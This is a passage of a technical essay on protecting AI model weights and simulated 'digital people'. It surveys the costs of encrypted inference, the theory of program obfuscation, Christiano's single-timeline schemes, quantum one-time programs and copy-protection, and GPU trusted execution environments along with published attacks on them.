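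Most recent work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted polynomial and has the same problem. *FESC* (2026) explains that a CKKS ciphertext starts with a fixed budget of levels, which multiplications use up. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses a budget of 13. When the levels run out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, a technique the American cryptographer Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and produces a fresh encryption of the same numbers. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, which is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

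Neural networks make this worse because they do more than add and multiply. They also compute exponentials, divisions, square roots and other non-linear functions between the large matrix multiplications, and the server has to replace each one with a polynomial approximation. Kanpak and Unat used a polynomial of degree 47 for one such function. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the degree that grows in proportion to the range of inputs the polynomial has to cover. Language models produce a few internal values far larger than all the others, so the polynomial has to cover a wider range. Fan and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many smaller ones.

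Encryption also complicates choosing the next token. An ordinary server finds the highest of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 scores and looks up one entry in a table. To hide the chosen token from its operator, the server has to process every entry. Kanpak and Unat did this and found that when the top two scores were close, approximation errors sometimes caused the server to choose the token with the second-highest score.

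### Splitting the numbers instead

Multi-party computation splits each weight between servers and has no noise to control. Suppose that only the last two digits of a number count. A developer can split the weight 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and the weight 5 into 18 and 87, which add up to 105. One server gets the first number of each pair and another gets the second, so each sees only random numbers, as with a one-time pad. To add the weights, one server computes 62 + 18 = 80 and the other computes 45 + 87 = 132, which becomes 32. Adding the two results gives 112, which becomes 12, the sum of the original weights.

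The servers can add without communicating, but multiplication involves shares from both, so they have to exchange messages. Non-linear steps are the slow part here too. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) attributes much of the delay to them and replaces them with simpler functions, which requires retraining the model. Adding parties also adds work. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed two very small models without any network delay, and the slower one took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 1.81 seconds with four. Some systems move work into a preparation phase, but in the two-server design of *FuseFSS* (2026), that requires new key material for every run of the model.

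If the weights are split into shares on separate servers, a thief who breaks into one server learns nothing about them. This protects the weights much less if the same people run all the servers. If a company spread the shares over three of its own data centres but had one team of administrators for all of them, break-ins would be harder, but stealing the weights by bribing staff would be almost as easy as before. Independent operators would be better, but the developer would have to rely on them not to collude, and sending messages between their sites would delay every token.

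### What encrypted inference costs

The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most tests of either method stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters. Larger models that have been tested include Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. *MOAI* (2026) lists how long each operation takes in one of that model's 32 layers, averaged over several queries processed together. These times add up to about 24 seconds per layer.

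| Source | Method and hardware | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | Llama-3-8B | 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt |
| *MOAI* | Homomorphic, GPU time per query | Llama-3-8B | About 770 seconds for a one-token input |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, one H100 | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 per token |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic, projected | Llama-3-8B | At least 1,569 seconds per token |
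| *From Models to Services*, on the system PUMA | Multi-party, three parties | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |

The rows are not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues run a whole prompt through the model once, which fills the ciphertexts efficiently, and the customer's machine prepares the input. Kanpak and Unat generate text token by token, and the customer stays offline throughout.

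The weights of Llama-3-8B take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 reads its memory at roughly three terabytes a second. An ordinary pass through the model therefore takes at least 5 milliseconds, and perhaps 20 in practice. The six minutes that Fan and colleagues measured is about 20,000 to 70,000 times longer.

The methods are improving quickly. Fan and colleagues' design ran 4.5 times faster than an older one on the same chip and prompt. Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token for GPT-2 small from 4,715 seconds to 544, partly by keeping the conversation cache encrypted on the server, as *Cachemir* (2026) also does. But reaching ordinary speed would take about seven more 4.5-fold gains, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than Llama-3-8B. Even for a model with 70 billion parameters, Kanpak and Unat's formula gives 15,668 bootstraps per token, or about 1.6 hours, so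 a 500-token answer would take about a month.

Four H100 chips ran a small test model only 11 to 13 percent faster than one, because much of the work has to happen in sequence. Larger models should benefit more from extra chips, and *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that plans how to divide the work among them. Memory is also a constraint. With GPT-2 small, Kanpak and Unat's method filled a 64-gigabyte chip at a context of about 64 tokens.

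One compromise is to encrypt less of the computation, which reduces the overhead. In *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer delegates only the matrix multiplications to a server. In at least some tests with Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the first token arrived about twice as fast as when the same computer ran the whole model from disk. This is useful to a customer who wants to keep a prompt private, but not to a developer who wants to keep the weights secret, because the comparison only makes sense if the customer can have the model.

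### Whose secret it is

The two homomorphic systems with the most detailed measurements also leave the weights unencrypted on the server, so a thief who broke into either one could copy the model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Both systems keep only the prompt, the intermediate values and the answer secret, so the figures above measure the overhead of hiding that data from the host.

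A developer could encrypt the weights as well, and keep the key elsewhere. Matrix multiplications would then be slower, because both operands would be encrypted instead of one. The file would also be much larger. A ciphertext of the size Kanpak and Unat use consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and holds at most 32,768 numbers. If each coefficient took 500 bits, Kimi K3's weights would grow from 1.56 terabytes to about 700 terabytes, which would make a copy harder to smuggle out.

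The developer would still need a machine that decrypts answers for customers, and its key would decrypt the weights too. Schneier accepted this arrangement, in which a thief has to steal two things, in his correction. It is better than keeping the weights and the key on one server, and the machine with the key could be small and run very little software. With CKKS, decrypted results carry traces of the noise, and an attacker who sees those results can use them to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this problem by never sending decrypted results back to the server. A developer who sells answers to the public cannot count on keeping them from attackers, and would have to mask the noise before releasing them.

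Homomorphic encryption also doesn't protect against tampering. In the toy scheme, anyone can add 1 to an encrypted number, and the owner will decrypt a number that is 1 too high. Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, assume that the server may snoop but will follow the protocol. The three-party run in the table relies on the same assumption. Protecting against an intruder who changes the computation would require a separate proof that the server ran the correct one, which would take more computation.

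Computing on encrypted data can provide much of the secrecy in premise 2, but it is too slow for a commercial product, and the companies that now offer private inference rely on protected chips instead.

### Programs that anyone can run and nobody can read

Obfuscation would remove the need for a key to read the answers. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) gives the strongest definition, called a "virtual black box". Under this definition, someone who has the text of the obfuscated program can efficiently compute only what they could also compute by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The paper proves that no method achieves this for all programs.

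The core of the proof uses two programs. One, C, outputs a secret password when it receives a particular secret input, and zero otherwise. Somebody who can only send inputs to C will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. The other, D, takes the text of a program, runs that program on C's secret input, and outputs 1 if the result is the password. Anyone who has the text of C, however much an obfuscator has scrambled it, can give it to D and get a 1, and so learns that C doesn't always output zero. Somebody with only black-box access has no text to give to D, and so almost certainly can't learn this. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any working version of it.

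The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program is only approximately correct. Under common assumptions, it also covers threshold circuits of constant depth, which are closely related to simple neural networks with a fixed number of layers. However, Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexamples are somewhat contrived. The proof rules out a general tool that a developer could trust to obfuscate every model, but it doesn't show that a particular language model cannot be obfuscated.

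Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions, the most important of which is indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can tell in reasonable time which of them an obfuscated program came from. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) repeats a simple argument that this is possible if the obfuscator can take unlimited time. The obfuscator searches through all programs of that size and outputs the alphabetically first one that computes the same function, so both programs are turned into the same text.

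This promise is hard to interpret for a model's weights. A developer can reorder the units within a layer without changing any answer, and the obfuscated program would hide the original order, but that order is worthless to a thief. It is less clear whether the program would hide anything valuable. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is the best possible, in the sense that its output leaks no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. This guarantee is strong but relative. If every program that behaves like the model reveals how the model works, the obfuscated one does too.

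Even ideal obfuscation would not stop a thief from copying the program and running it, but it could make the copy less useful. The developer might build in a check so that the program answers only requests with a valid digital signature, and a thief who could not understand the code could not remove the check. The software person in Christiano's essay would also want roughly this ability to keep a program's secrets hidden on somebody else's machine.

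For years, every proposed construction depended on assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, presented at a leading theory conference in 2021, gave the first construction from four problems with a longer history:

- Learning with errors (LWE): nobody can distinguish the slightly wrong linear equations behind lattice encryption from random ones.
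- Learning parity with noise (LPN): the same holds when only a few of the equations contain errors, but those errors can be large.
- Local pseudorandom generators: some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- SXDH: in certain pairs of groups, which in practice come from elliptic curves, nobody can distinguish the shared secret of a standard key exchange from a random value.

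All four have to withstand attackers with more than polynomial time. The construction hides the generator's input behind LPN equations. Few of the equations contain errors, so a short set of corrections lets a later step compute the generator's output using products of only two secret numbers, the most that elliptic curves can handle.

Given its assumptions, the theorem shows that such obfuscation can exist. It shows only that the work grows as some power of the program's size, which leaves the amount of work for a real program almost entirely open. A language model would be a hard first case. One token from Llama-3-8B takes about 8 billion multiplications, and at roughly a thousand logic gates each, that makes some 10¹³ gates to obfuscate. Today's commercial obfuscation tools rename variables and complicate a program's structure. Barak and colleagues call such methods heuristic, meaning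 that there is no proof that they are secure.

### What the 2026 discoveries change

CKKS depends on Ring-LWE, a version of LWE with the repeating algebraic structure that Anthropic's lattice attack uses. It also depends on the assumption that it is safe to publish an encrypted copy of the key, as bootstrapping requires. The attack on HAWK is irrelevant here, but the lattice attack could matter more for homomorphic encryption than for the web, because it scales well with block size. Homomorphic schemes use very few, very large blocks, of size 65,536 in Kanpak and Unat's case, while ML-KEM uses blocks of size 256. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the company says the new method is faster only for very large keys.

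For a fixed number of blocks, the formula from CIRG gives n raised to the power c log n, where c is a constant. If n is 65,536 and the logarithm is base 2, this equals 2 to the power 256c. To undercut the security that Kanpak and Unat claim, the attack would have to take fewer than about 2¹²⁸ operations, so c would have to be below one half. CIRG's estimate for the smallest version of ML-KEM, which has two blocks, implies that c is above 15. The constant is presumably smaller for Ring-LWE, but it would have to be about thirty times smaller for the attack to undercut the claimed security.

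The attack applies only to some versions of Ring-LWE, and this rough calculation suggests that encrypted inference is probably safe from the current attack, even if someone builds a large quantum computer. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, which would matter most for conversations that have to stay secret for decades.

Multi-party computation depends least on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Splitting a number into random shares hides it without any such assumption, as long as the parties do not collude. But practical protocols usually generate much of their randomness with ciphers such as AES. Two-party versions also use public-key methods to exchange information about the shares, often based on lattices or elliptic curves.

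The obfuscation construction is more exposed. Its LWE assumption concerns lattices without the repeating structure, and Anthropic found no better attack on those. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the company's four lattice papers support the security of lattice encryption. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns problems closely related to local generators, but it saves no time on any problem small enough for a computer to store.

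SXDH is the weak point because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break it. The undisclosed weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December may threaten it even without a quantum computer. The New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*). The newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known about it since at least October. The report supports Valsorda's guess but does not establish whether the weakness extends to the special curves that obfuscation needs. If the weakness does extend to them, the construction could lose its proof of security.

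Cryptographers have proposed obfuscators that avoid elliptic curves and are meant to resist quantum computers. But *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) still calls them candidates, and the newest one it describes depends partly on Equivocal LWE, a variant of the learning with errors (LWE) problem that the obfuscator's designers introduced.

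## Preventing a running system from being copied or rewound

A thief can copy and run even an ideally obfuscated program, which for a developer means piracy. Paul Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* considers the same threat to a "digital person", a term Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* uses for a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment. A thief could run thousands of copies of that person in horrible conditions.

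Christiano called protection against unauthorised copying and rewinding the right to "a single timeline". In the comments, he described the whole exercise as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction. But cryptographers now study this problem seriously, and some give AI models as an example.

### The home and its controller

The designer first writes a simple virtual environment, the "home", in which the person decides what to see and hear, which messages to let in and when to pause. The designer then obfuscates the person and the home together as one program, distributes the result and destroys any unprotected copies. An outsider can send messages to the home but cannot directly access the person's senses or memories.

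Obfuscation works on circuits, which take an input, produce an output and stop, whereas a person has to keep going. Christiano therefore obfuscates a single step of the simulation, inside a controller that contains a secret key. Between steps the host, meaning whoever owns the hardware, stores the person's state in encrypted and signed form. Each step goes as follows:

1. The host gives the controller the stored state and a new input.
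2. The controller checks the signature on the state and stops if it is invalid.
3. It decrypts the state.
4. It runs the person and the home forward by one step, which produces a new state and an output.
5. It encrypts and signs the new state and returns it with the output.

The host never sees the system's decrypted state, and any change to it makes the signature check fail. But the host can still switch the system off, run several copies of it, or restore an old state, whose signature is still valid.

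### Guesses about the cost

Christiano guessed that obfuscating everything would slow the computation by a factor of about 10¹⁰. On hardware that would otherwise run the person in real time, simulating one second of the person's life would take about 317 years. He doubted that research would ever make full obfuscation fast enough, so he looked for ways to obfuscate less.

One option is to run most of the computation under homomorphic encryption and obfuscate only a small controller that verifies and decrypts the results. He guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow computation by two to three orders of magnitude, so that each second of life would take between two and seventeen minutes to compute. In 2026, Fan and colleagues measured a slowdown of at least 20,000-fold on a small language model.

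Another approach is to let an untrusted machine do the computation and supply a short proof that it did so correctly, which the controller checks. Christiano could imagine this taking closer to 2 times than 100 times as much computation as the original. Such a proof protects the result from tampering but hides nothing, so the computation would have to be disguised some other way. He thought the disguise might also take little extra computation, since whoever runs the machine can know that it is simulating a brain, as long as they can't learn the brain's state.

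Christiano would not have been surprised by a factor of 2 for the whole scheme, but he also found 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. That range is so wide that the true factor is largely unknown. The obfuscated part is the hardest to estimate because there is no practical figure for the work involved in the construction by Jain and colleagues.

### Ways to fail with good cryptography, and with bad

The cryptography could break because one of its assumptions is wrong, someone builds a much larger computer, or the implementation is careless. A wrong assumption looks more likely than it did in 2021, given that the best-founded obfuscation construction depends partly on elliptic curves.

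The home's software could also have a flaw. A host can send it trillions of malicious inputs, looking for one that makes it reveal the person's code. Christiano thought such an attack would succeed with today's software engineering unless the home was extremely simple. In the long run, he expected a secure home to be easier to write than cryptography that runs fast enough.

The occupant might also be persuaded to give away their own code. They could arrange not to have access to it, but Christiano thought that enough persuasion would probably still get them into trouble somehow.

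Rewinding makes persuasion far more dangerous. Suppose a manipulative message has a one-in-a-million chance of working. A host who saves the person's state and tries a billion different such messages, restoring the state after each attempt, can expect about a thousand successes. The person remembers none of the failed attempts, but may have revealed things during them that the host can use in later ones.

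### Why software alone cannot prevent rewinding

A program could include a rule against running twice from the same point. To apply the rule, it would need a record that it had already run, and the host controls every place where it could keep one. The host can save the contents of the whole machine, run the program, and then restore everything, including the record, to its saved state. Random numbers don't help, because the program has to get them from the same machine.

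Cryptographers call rewinding a program to an earlier state a reset attack. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, illustrates it with a program that releases a document to anyone who enters the right four-digit PIN, but allows only one guess. On an ordinary computer, an attacker who resets the machine after each wrong guess will get the document within 10,000 tries. Obfuscating the program doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read its code.

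The record therefore has to be kept where the host cannot rewind it. One of Christiano's readers suggested a public blockchain. Digital people would regularly post a hash of their state, wait for many new blocks, and refuse to continue if they saw too many posts from their own copies. A host could show them a fake chain, but extending it convincingly would take a lot of computing power. The reader conceded that this limits only the number of distinct copies, since exact copies would all post the same hash.

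### A counter, or a great many small devices

Christiano's first remedy is a small tamper-resistant device with a signing key and a counter. The host must submit each input to the device, which signs the input together with the counter's current value and then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the device has signed it for the person's current step.

A system can resist being rewound if it accepts only messages signed by a device that signs one message per step. Suppose the host saves the system at step 41, sends it a message and dislikes the reply. The host can restore the saved state, but the device has moved on to step 42 and will not sign a second message for step 41. To permit a copy, the system needs the public key of another such device, ideally a key that the manufacturer has signed. A trusted third party could replace the device, but every new input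 would then require a network round trip.

This rules out alternative histories, but the host can still replay the original message with its original signature on any number of machines and get the same result each time. The design leaves open the philosophical question of whether repeating a bad hour exactly harms anyone further. It also fails if somebody extracts the device's key or resets its counter, and researchers have broken many chips that were supposed to prevent this.

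Christiano's second remedy needs an even simpler device, which a trusted manufacturer makes in large numbers. Each device holds two secrets and reveals whichever one the host asks for, but never both. To advance a person by one step, the host submits the input and the serial numbers of 100 unused devices for the following step. The controller hashes all this into a string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the host must take from the corresponding device in the set of 100 he chose earlier for the current step. If he rewinds and tries another input, at least one bit changes, so he needs a secret that a device will no longer reveal.

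The number 100 was presumably illustrative. Two inputs with the same hash would defeat the check, and finding such a pair takes only about 2⁵⁰ attempts with a 100-bit hash, so 256 devices per input would be safer. Even with 100, a home that accepted one input per second would use up 8.64 million devices a day.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), had already proposed this kind of device under the name "one-time memory". They used it to build a program that a user can run only once, on an input of his choice. The programmer assigns two random keys to every wire in the program's circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. She encrypts each logic gate so that a key from each incoming wire unlocks exactly one key for the outgoing wire. She puts the two keys for each input wire into a one-time memory. The user takes one key per input bit, so he can compute one answer but lacks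 the keys to try a different input. His own untrusted computer does nearly all the computation.

A shielded processor with a counter could also enforce a single run. Goldwasser and colleagues argued against it because the processor uses its secret key at every step, so a single leak can expose everything. A one-time memory holds two keys, releases the one the user asks for, and never reads the other. They had to assume only that memory the device never reads does not leak, and that nobody can reset the bit that records whether the device has been used.

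These requirements are modest, but in 2022 Green knew of no one who had built the devices. He and his colleagues tried to imitate them using an existing feature of phones and cloud services that stores a key behind a passcode and erases it after too many wrong guesses. With two such stores that each allow one guess, an honest user always gets the key they want, but a dishonest user has a one in two chance of getting both. Lowering that chance takes many more stores for every bit of input.

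### A secret that nobody can duplicate

Both remedies require trusting a manufacturer. Quantum mechanics might remove that requirement, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. A quantum computer can hold a combination of two values, called a superposition. Measuring the superposition yields one value and destroys the combination.

In Christiano's third remedy, the host keeps a small quantum computer next to the ordinary one to store secrets. Each secret is a superposition of two values that give the same output under a function that is hard to invert. The host can measure the superposition to get one of the values, or measure it differently to prove that he had the superposition, but finding both values is infeasible. Before each step, the obfuscated controller sends encrypted instructions that transform the secrets into new ones, then requires measurements that prove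 the change is irreversible. To allow a copy, it could expand 100 secrets to 400, use up 200 in checking, and give 100 to each copy.

Christiano gave this idea "at least 85% odds" of working, though he said it needed new ideas and some of an expert's time. He had worked on related protocols, so his estimate is informed, but it is not a proof. Each new input would also require consulting a quantum computer, which would cause delays if that computer were elsewhere.

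The protection starts only when the person sets up the first quantum secret. A state saved the day before contains the whole person but no secret, so a host who has it can start it a thousand times and let each copy set up its own secret. Each copy then has a valid secret and no way to detect the others, and no later precaution can fix this. The counter has the same weakness if a person adopts it late. Similarly, encrypting a model's weights does not protect copies that somebody has already made.

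The scheme also fails if the host has a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home in superposition, because the host can then undo a step along with all its measurements. Christiano expected such machines to exist eventually. Until then, people could make their old saved states useless by having the scheme's quantum computer periodically destroy and replace its secret.

### What cryptographers have proved

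That exception for very large quantum computers is the central difficulty in the formal work on quantum one-time programs. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why no quantum state can limit a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, to a single run. The user runs the program in superposition and measures only the output. Because the output was certain in advance, measuring it does not disturb the state. The user can then run the computation backwards to restore the original state and start again with a different input.

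Programs with unpredictable outputs are more promising, because measuring an unpredictable output disturbs the state. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) describes a scheme meant to cover generative AI models, among other programs. The user gets an obfuscated program and a quantum token. Measuring part of the token in one way produces a signature on the bit 0, and measuring it in another way produces a signature on the bit 1, but making either measurement rules out the other. The token therefore works like the one-of-two device, except that it relies on a law of physics instead of the manufacturer's promise. The program runs only on an input that the user has signed with a token, and it takes its random numbers from a hash of the input and the signature.

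The token's size does not depend on the program's size, so a small quantum computer could in principle protect a very large model. The obfuscated program, however, would have all the overhead described in the previous section. The proof assumes ideal obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues showed no general method can achieve. It also requires every input to have many possible outputs, so it does not cover a model set to always choose the most likely token.

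Unpredictable wording may not be enough either. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that if some feature of the output is certain, a user can extract that feature for many inputs. Somebody trying to manipulate a digital person may care only whether the person agrees to a message. If that decision is certain for each message and only the phrasing of the reply varies, a host with a big enough quantum computer could test one message after another. The same paper shows that, under a plausible hardness assumption, no general method makes one-time programs that always leak as little as possible, whereas indistinguishability obfuscation gives that kind of guarantee for programs that people may run repeatedly.

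A digital person or an assistant with memory also has a state that changes with every input. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to formalizing Christiano's single timeline. Its scheme prevents users from forking a program's state or rolling it back, and the paper gives a powerful AI model as one example of such a program. The scheme uses quantum tokens, each of which has a serial number and can sign only one input. The program runs a step only if it receives its current state, signed together with the token's serial number. It then signs the new state with the next token's serial number. To continue from the same state in two different ways, a user would have to sign two inputs with one token or forge the program's signature.

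Liu and colleagues let users make their own tokens, because even the maker of this kind of token cannot make two with the same serial number. A user can also transfer the program to someone else by sending ordinary messages. The transfer uses up the sender's token, and the recipient continues from the same state. A digital person would need roughly this to move to a new host without leaving a working copy behind.

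The proof again assumes that the obfuscated program is ideal, and removing that assumption remains future work. Users can still undo a computation whose result is predictable, so the theorem limits them to one "effective" history rather than one physical run.

An alternative is to stop anyone from running the program in superposition. Stambler (2025), in *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*, builds a chain of one-time programs in which each run produces the next program along with its answer. The links between programs are classical, which avoids the need for long-term storage of quantum states, still beyond the hardware of the time. But the scheme relies on a component that accepts only non-quantum inputs. Stambler suggests using protected chips, custom hardware or a trusted third party, all of which require the kind of trust that the quantum secret was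 supposed to remove.

### Copy-protection without a limit on use

A software company may let customers run its program as often as they like but want to stop them from making a second working copy. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) proposed encoding the program in a quantum state that a customer can use repeatedly but cannot split into two useful states. This addresses copying but not rewinding, because a host with only one copy could still try many messages on it.

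Aaronson also pointed out that no scheme can protect a program that somebody can work out from its answers, because that person can write down what they have learned and copy it. He proved that copy-protection is possible for programs that nobody can learn this way, but only with the help of an idealised quantum black box. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) cites a later result by Ananth and La Placa that, under certain assumptions, some contrived programs cannot be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their answers.

 

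Recent progress has been fast. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, copy-protect several general classes of program without a black box. Copy-protecting one of these classes, programs that only check whether an input matches a secret password, had been an open problem since Aaronson raised it. Security holds even when both would-be pirates face the same test, such as the same encrypted television broadcast. But the method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, and neither a language model nor a simulated brain obviously belongs to any of the classes it covers.

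### Objections from readers

One of Christiano's readers pointed out that Aaronson's limit has a counterpart for digital people. A host who records enough of a person's conversations could train a model to imitate that person and practice manipulating the imitation as often as he likes. If he already had models trained on many other people, he might need surprisingly few conversations. Neither a counter nor a quantum secret would prevent this, because the host never rewinds the real person.

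Another reader objected that retreating into the home amounts to solitary confinement. Christiano replied that two people could each stay in their own home and have a call that felt like being in the same room. The reader pointed out that a captor would control the connection. Christiano agreed that a captive could not talk to friends, but said the captive could still pause themselves or do other things at home.

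The same reader worried about deletion. The scheme does nothing to prevent it, and also makes backups nearly useless. Restoring last year's backup is a form of rewinding, so the controller would accept it only if somebody supplied every input since then, in order and with the original signatures. A hostile host is unlikely to have kept those inputs. One answer was that a host who cannot exploit a person has little reason to run them, and that not being run is better than being at the host's mercy. That preference is reasonable, but people who value survival above all might choose to go without the protection.

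Physical control of one's own hardware remained "plan A", but Christiano guessed that most digital people would depend on somebody else's infrastructure, because they would live in densely packed computing "cities" so that they could talk to the people they cared about without long delays.

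## Chips that shield a computation from the machine's owner

Companies run private inference on protected chips that contain trusted execution environments, areas that keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. The weights and the customer's prompt are unencrypted inside these areas, so the model runs at close to normal speed. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's summary of a 2025 attack on such chips, lists training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats among the chips' uses.

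Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this technology separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Premise 2 therefore depends on how well the manufacturer designed the chip and who can get at the chip with tools, rather than on a hard mathematical problem, as it does with homomorphic encryption.

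### From a secret in the chip to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run an encrypted model on a rented server. The protection begins at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. The chip derives a signing key from this secret. The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

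When the server starts, a small program built into the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of code before running it. That code checks the piece after it, and so on. This keeps out code the manufacturer never approved, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The chip therefore records the version or hash of what it loads, so somebody can check later whether the code was current.

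The server then sets up the protected area. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data with AES before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns. The host's software cannot access the key.

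At this point the developer has only the operator's word for all of this, and attestation is meant to provide evidence. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and requests a signed report from the chip, which contains the firmware versions, the hash of the software in the virtual machine, and the new public key. The report also contains a random number that the developer's key server has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The key server checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.

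The key server releases the AES key for the weights only if everything matches, and it encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and starts answering customers. The developer learns about the server running the virtual machine only from the signed report, so anyone who can forge a convincing report will receive the key.

### Extending the protection to a GPU

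Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, processors built for many calculations at once. For years the protection covered only the CPU, the server's main processor, until NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with the H100. NVIDIA has published little about how the system works, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced the design together from patents, talks, the open part of NVIDIA's software and their own experiments (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

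The GPU has its own identity key, stored in fuses, and its own checked start-up. In protected mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a region that can take up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. Since the CPU and the GPU cannot read each other's protected memory, they exchange encrypted data through a buffer that the host can see. Each channel between them also keeps a running count, so a message that someone records and resends fails verification.

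The GPU's own memory is not encrypted. It sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model (the attacks it tries to stop) excludes attacks that open the package and probe the wires inside.

These protections work only with a protected CPU. A program on the CPU loads the weights, sends the GPU its commands and holds the keys for the link between the two chips, so a host that could read the CPU's memory could decrypt everything on that link. The software that checks the GPU's attestation also runs in the protected virtual machine. It verifies a chain of five certificates, checks with NVIDIA whether any of them has been revoked, and compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values.

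Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space of two H100s in four-byte steps. On the unprotected GPU, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with only 1,042 of about 4.2 million on the protected one. Without documentation from NVIDIA, the researchers could not tell what those fields were for.

The researchers also found several small leaks. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but the headers were not, and a host could sometimes infer the type of command from them. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing revealed something about a transfer's size. Some signals from the GPU that a task had finished were unprotected. None of these leaks exposes the weights, and one might expect such flaws in a complicated first version. The researchers reported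 them to NVIDIA.

A larger limitation was that NVIDIA's software then supported only one protected GPU per virtual machine. The type of H100 tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights would need at least 20 of them. Even with support for several GPUs, the H100 generation would not encrypt data on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation for a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe lists removing NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance. In 2025, a frontier model's running state could therefore cross between GPUs unencrypted even when its CPU link was protected.

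Some of the reconstruction remains guesswork. NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations identify different GPU processors as the source of the attestation report. A later version of the study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, still describes the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect. By Kerckhoffs's rule, the system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A closed design also gives outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes before an attacker does.

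### Three attacks through the memory modules

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on protected CPUs. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs physical access to the server.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted the key an SGX machine uses for attestation, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took under 45 minutes.

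Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. Unlike WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, this device can also redirect memory accesses. The researchers say it allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). The software fixes that Intel and AMD added after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, did not stop Battering RAM.

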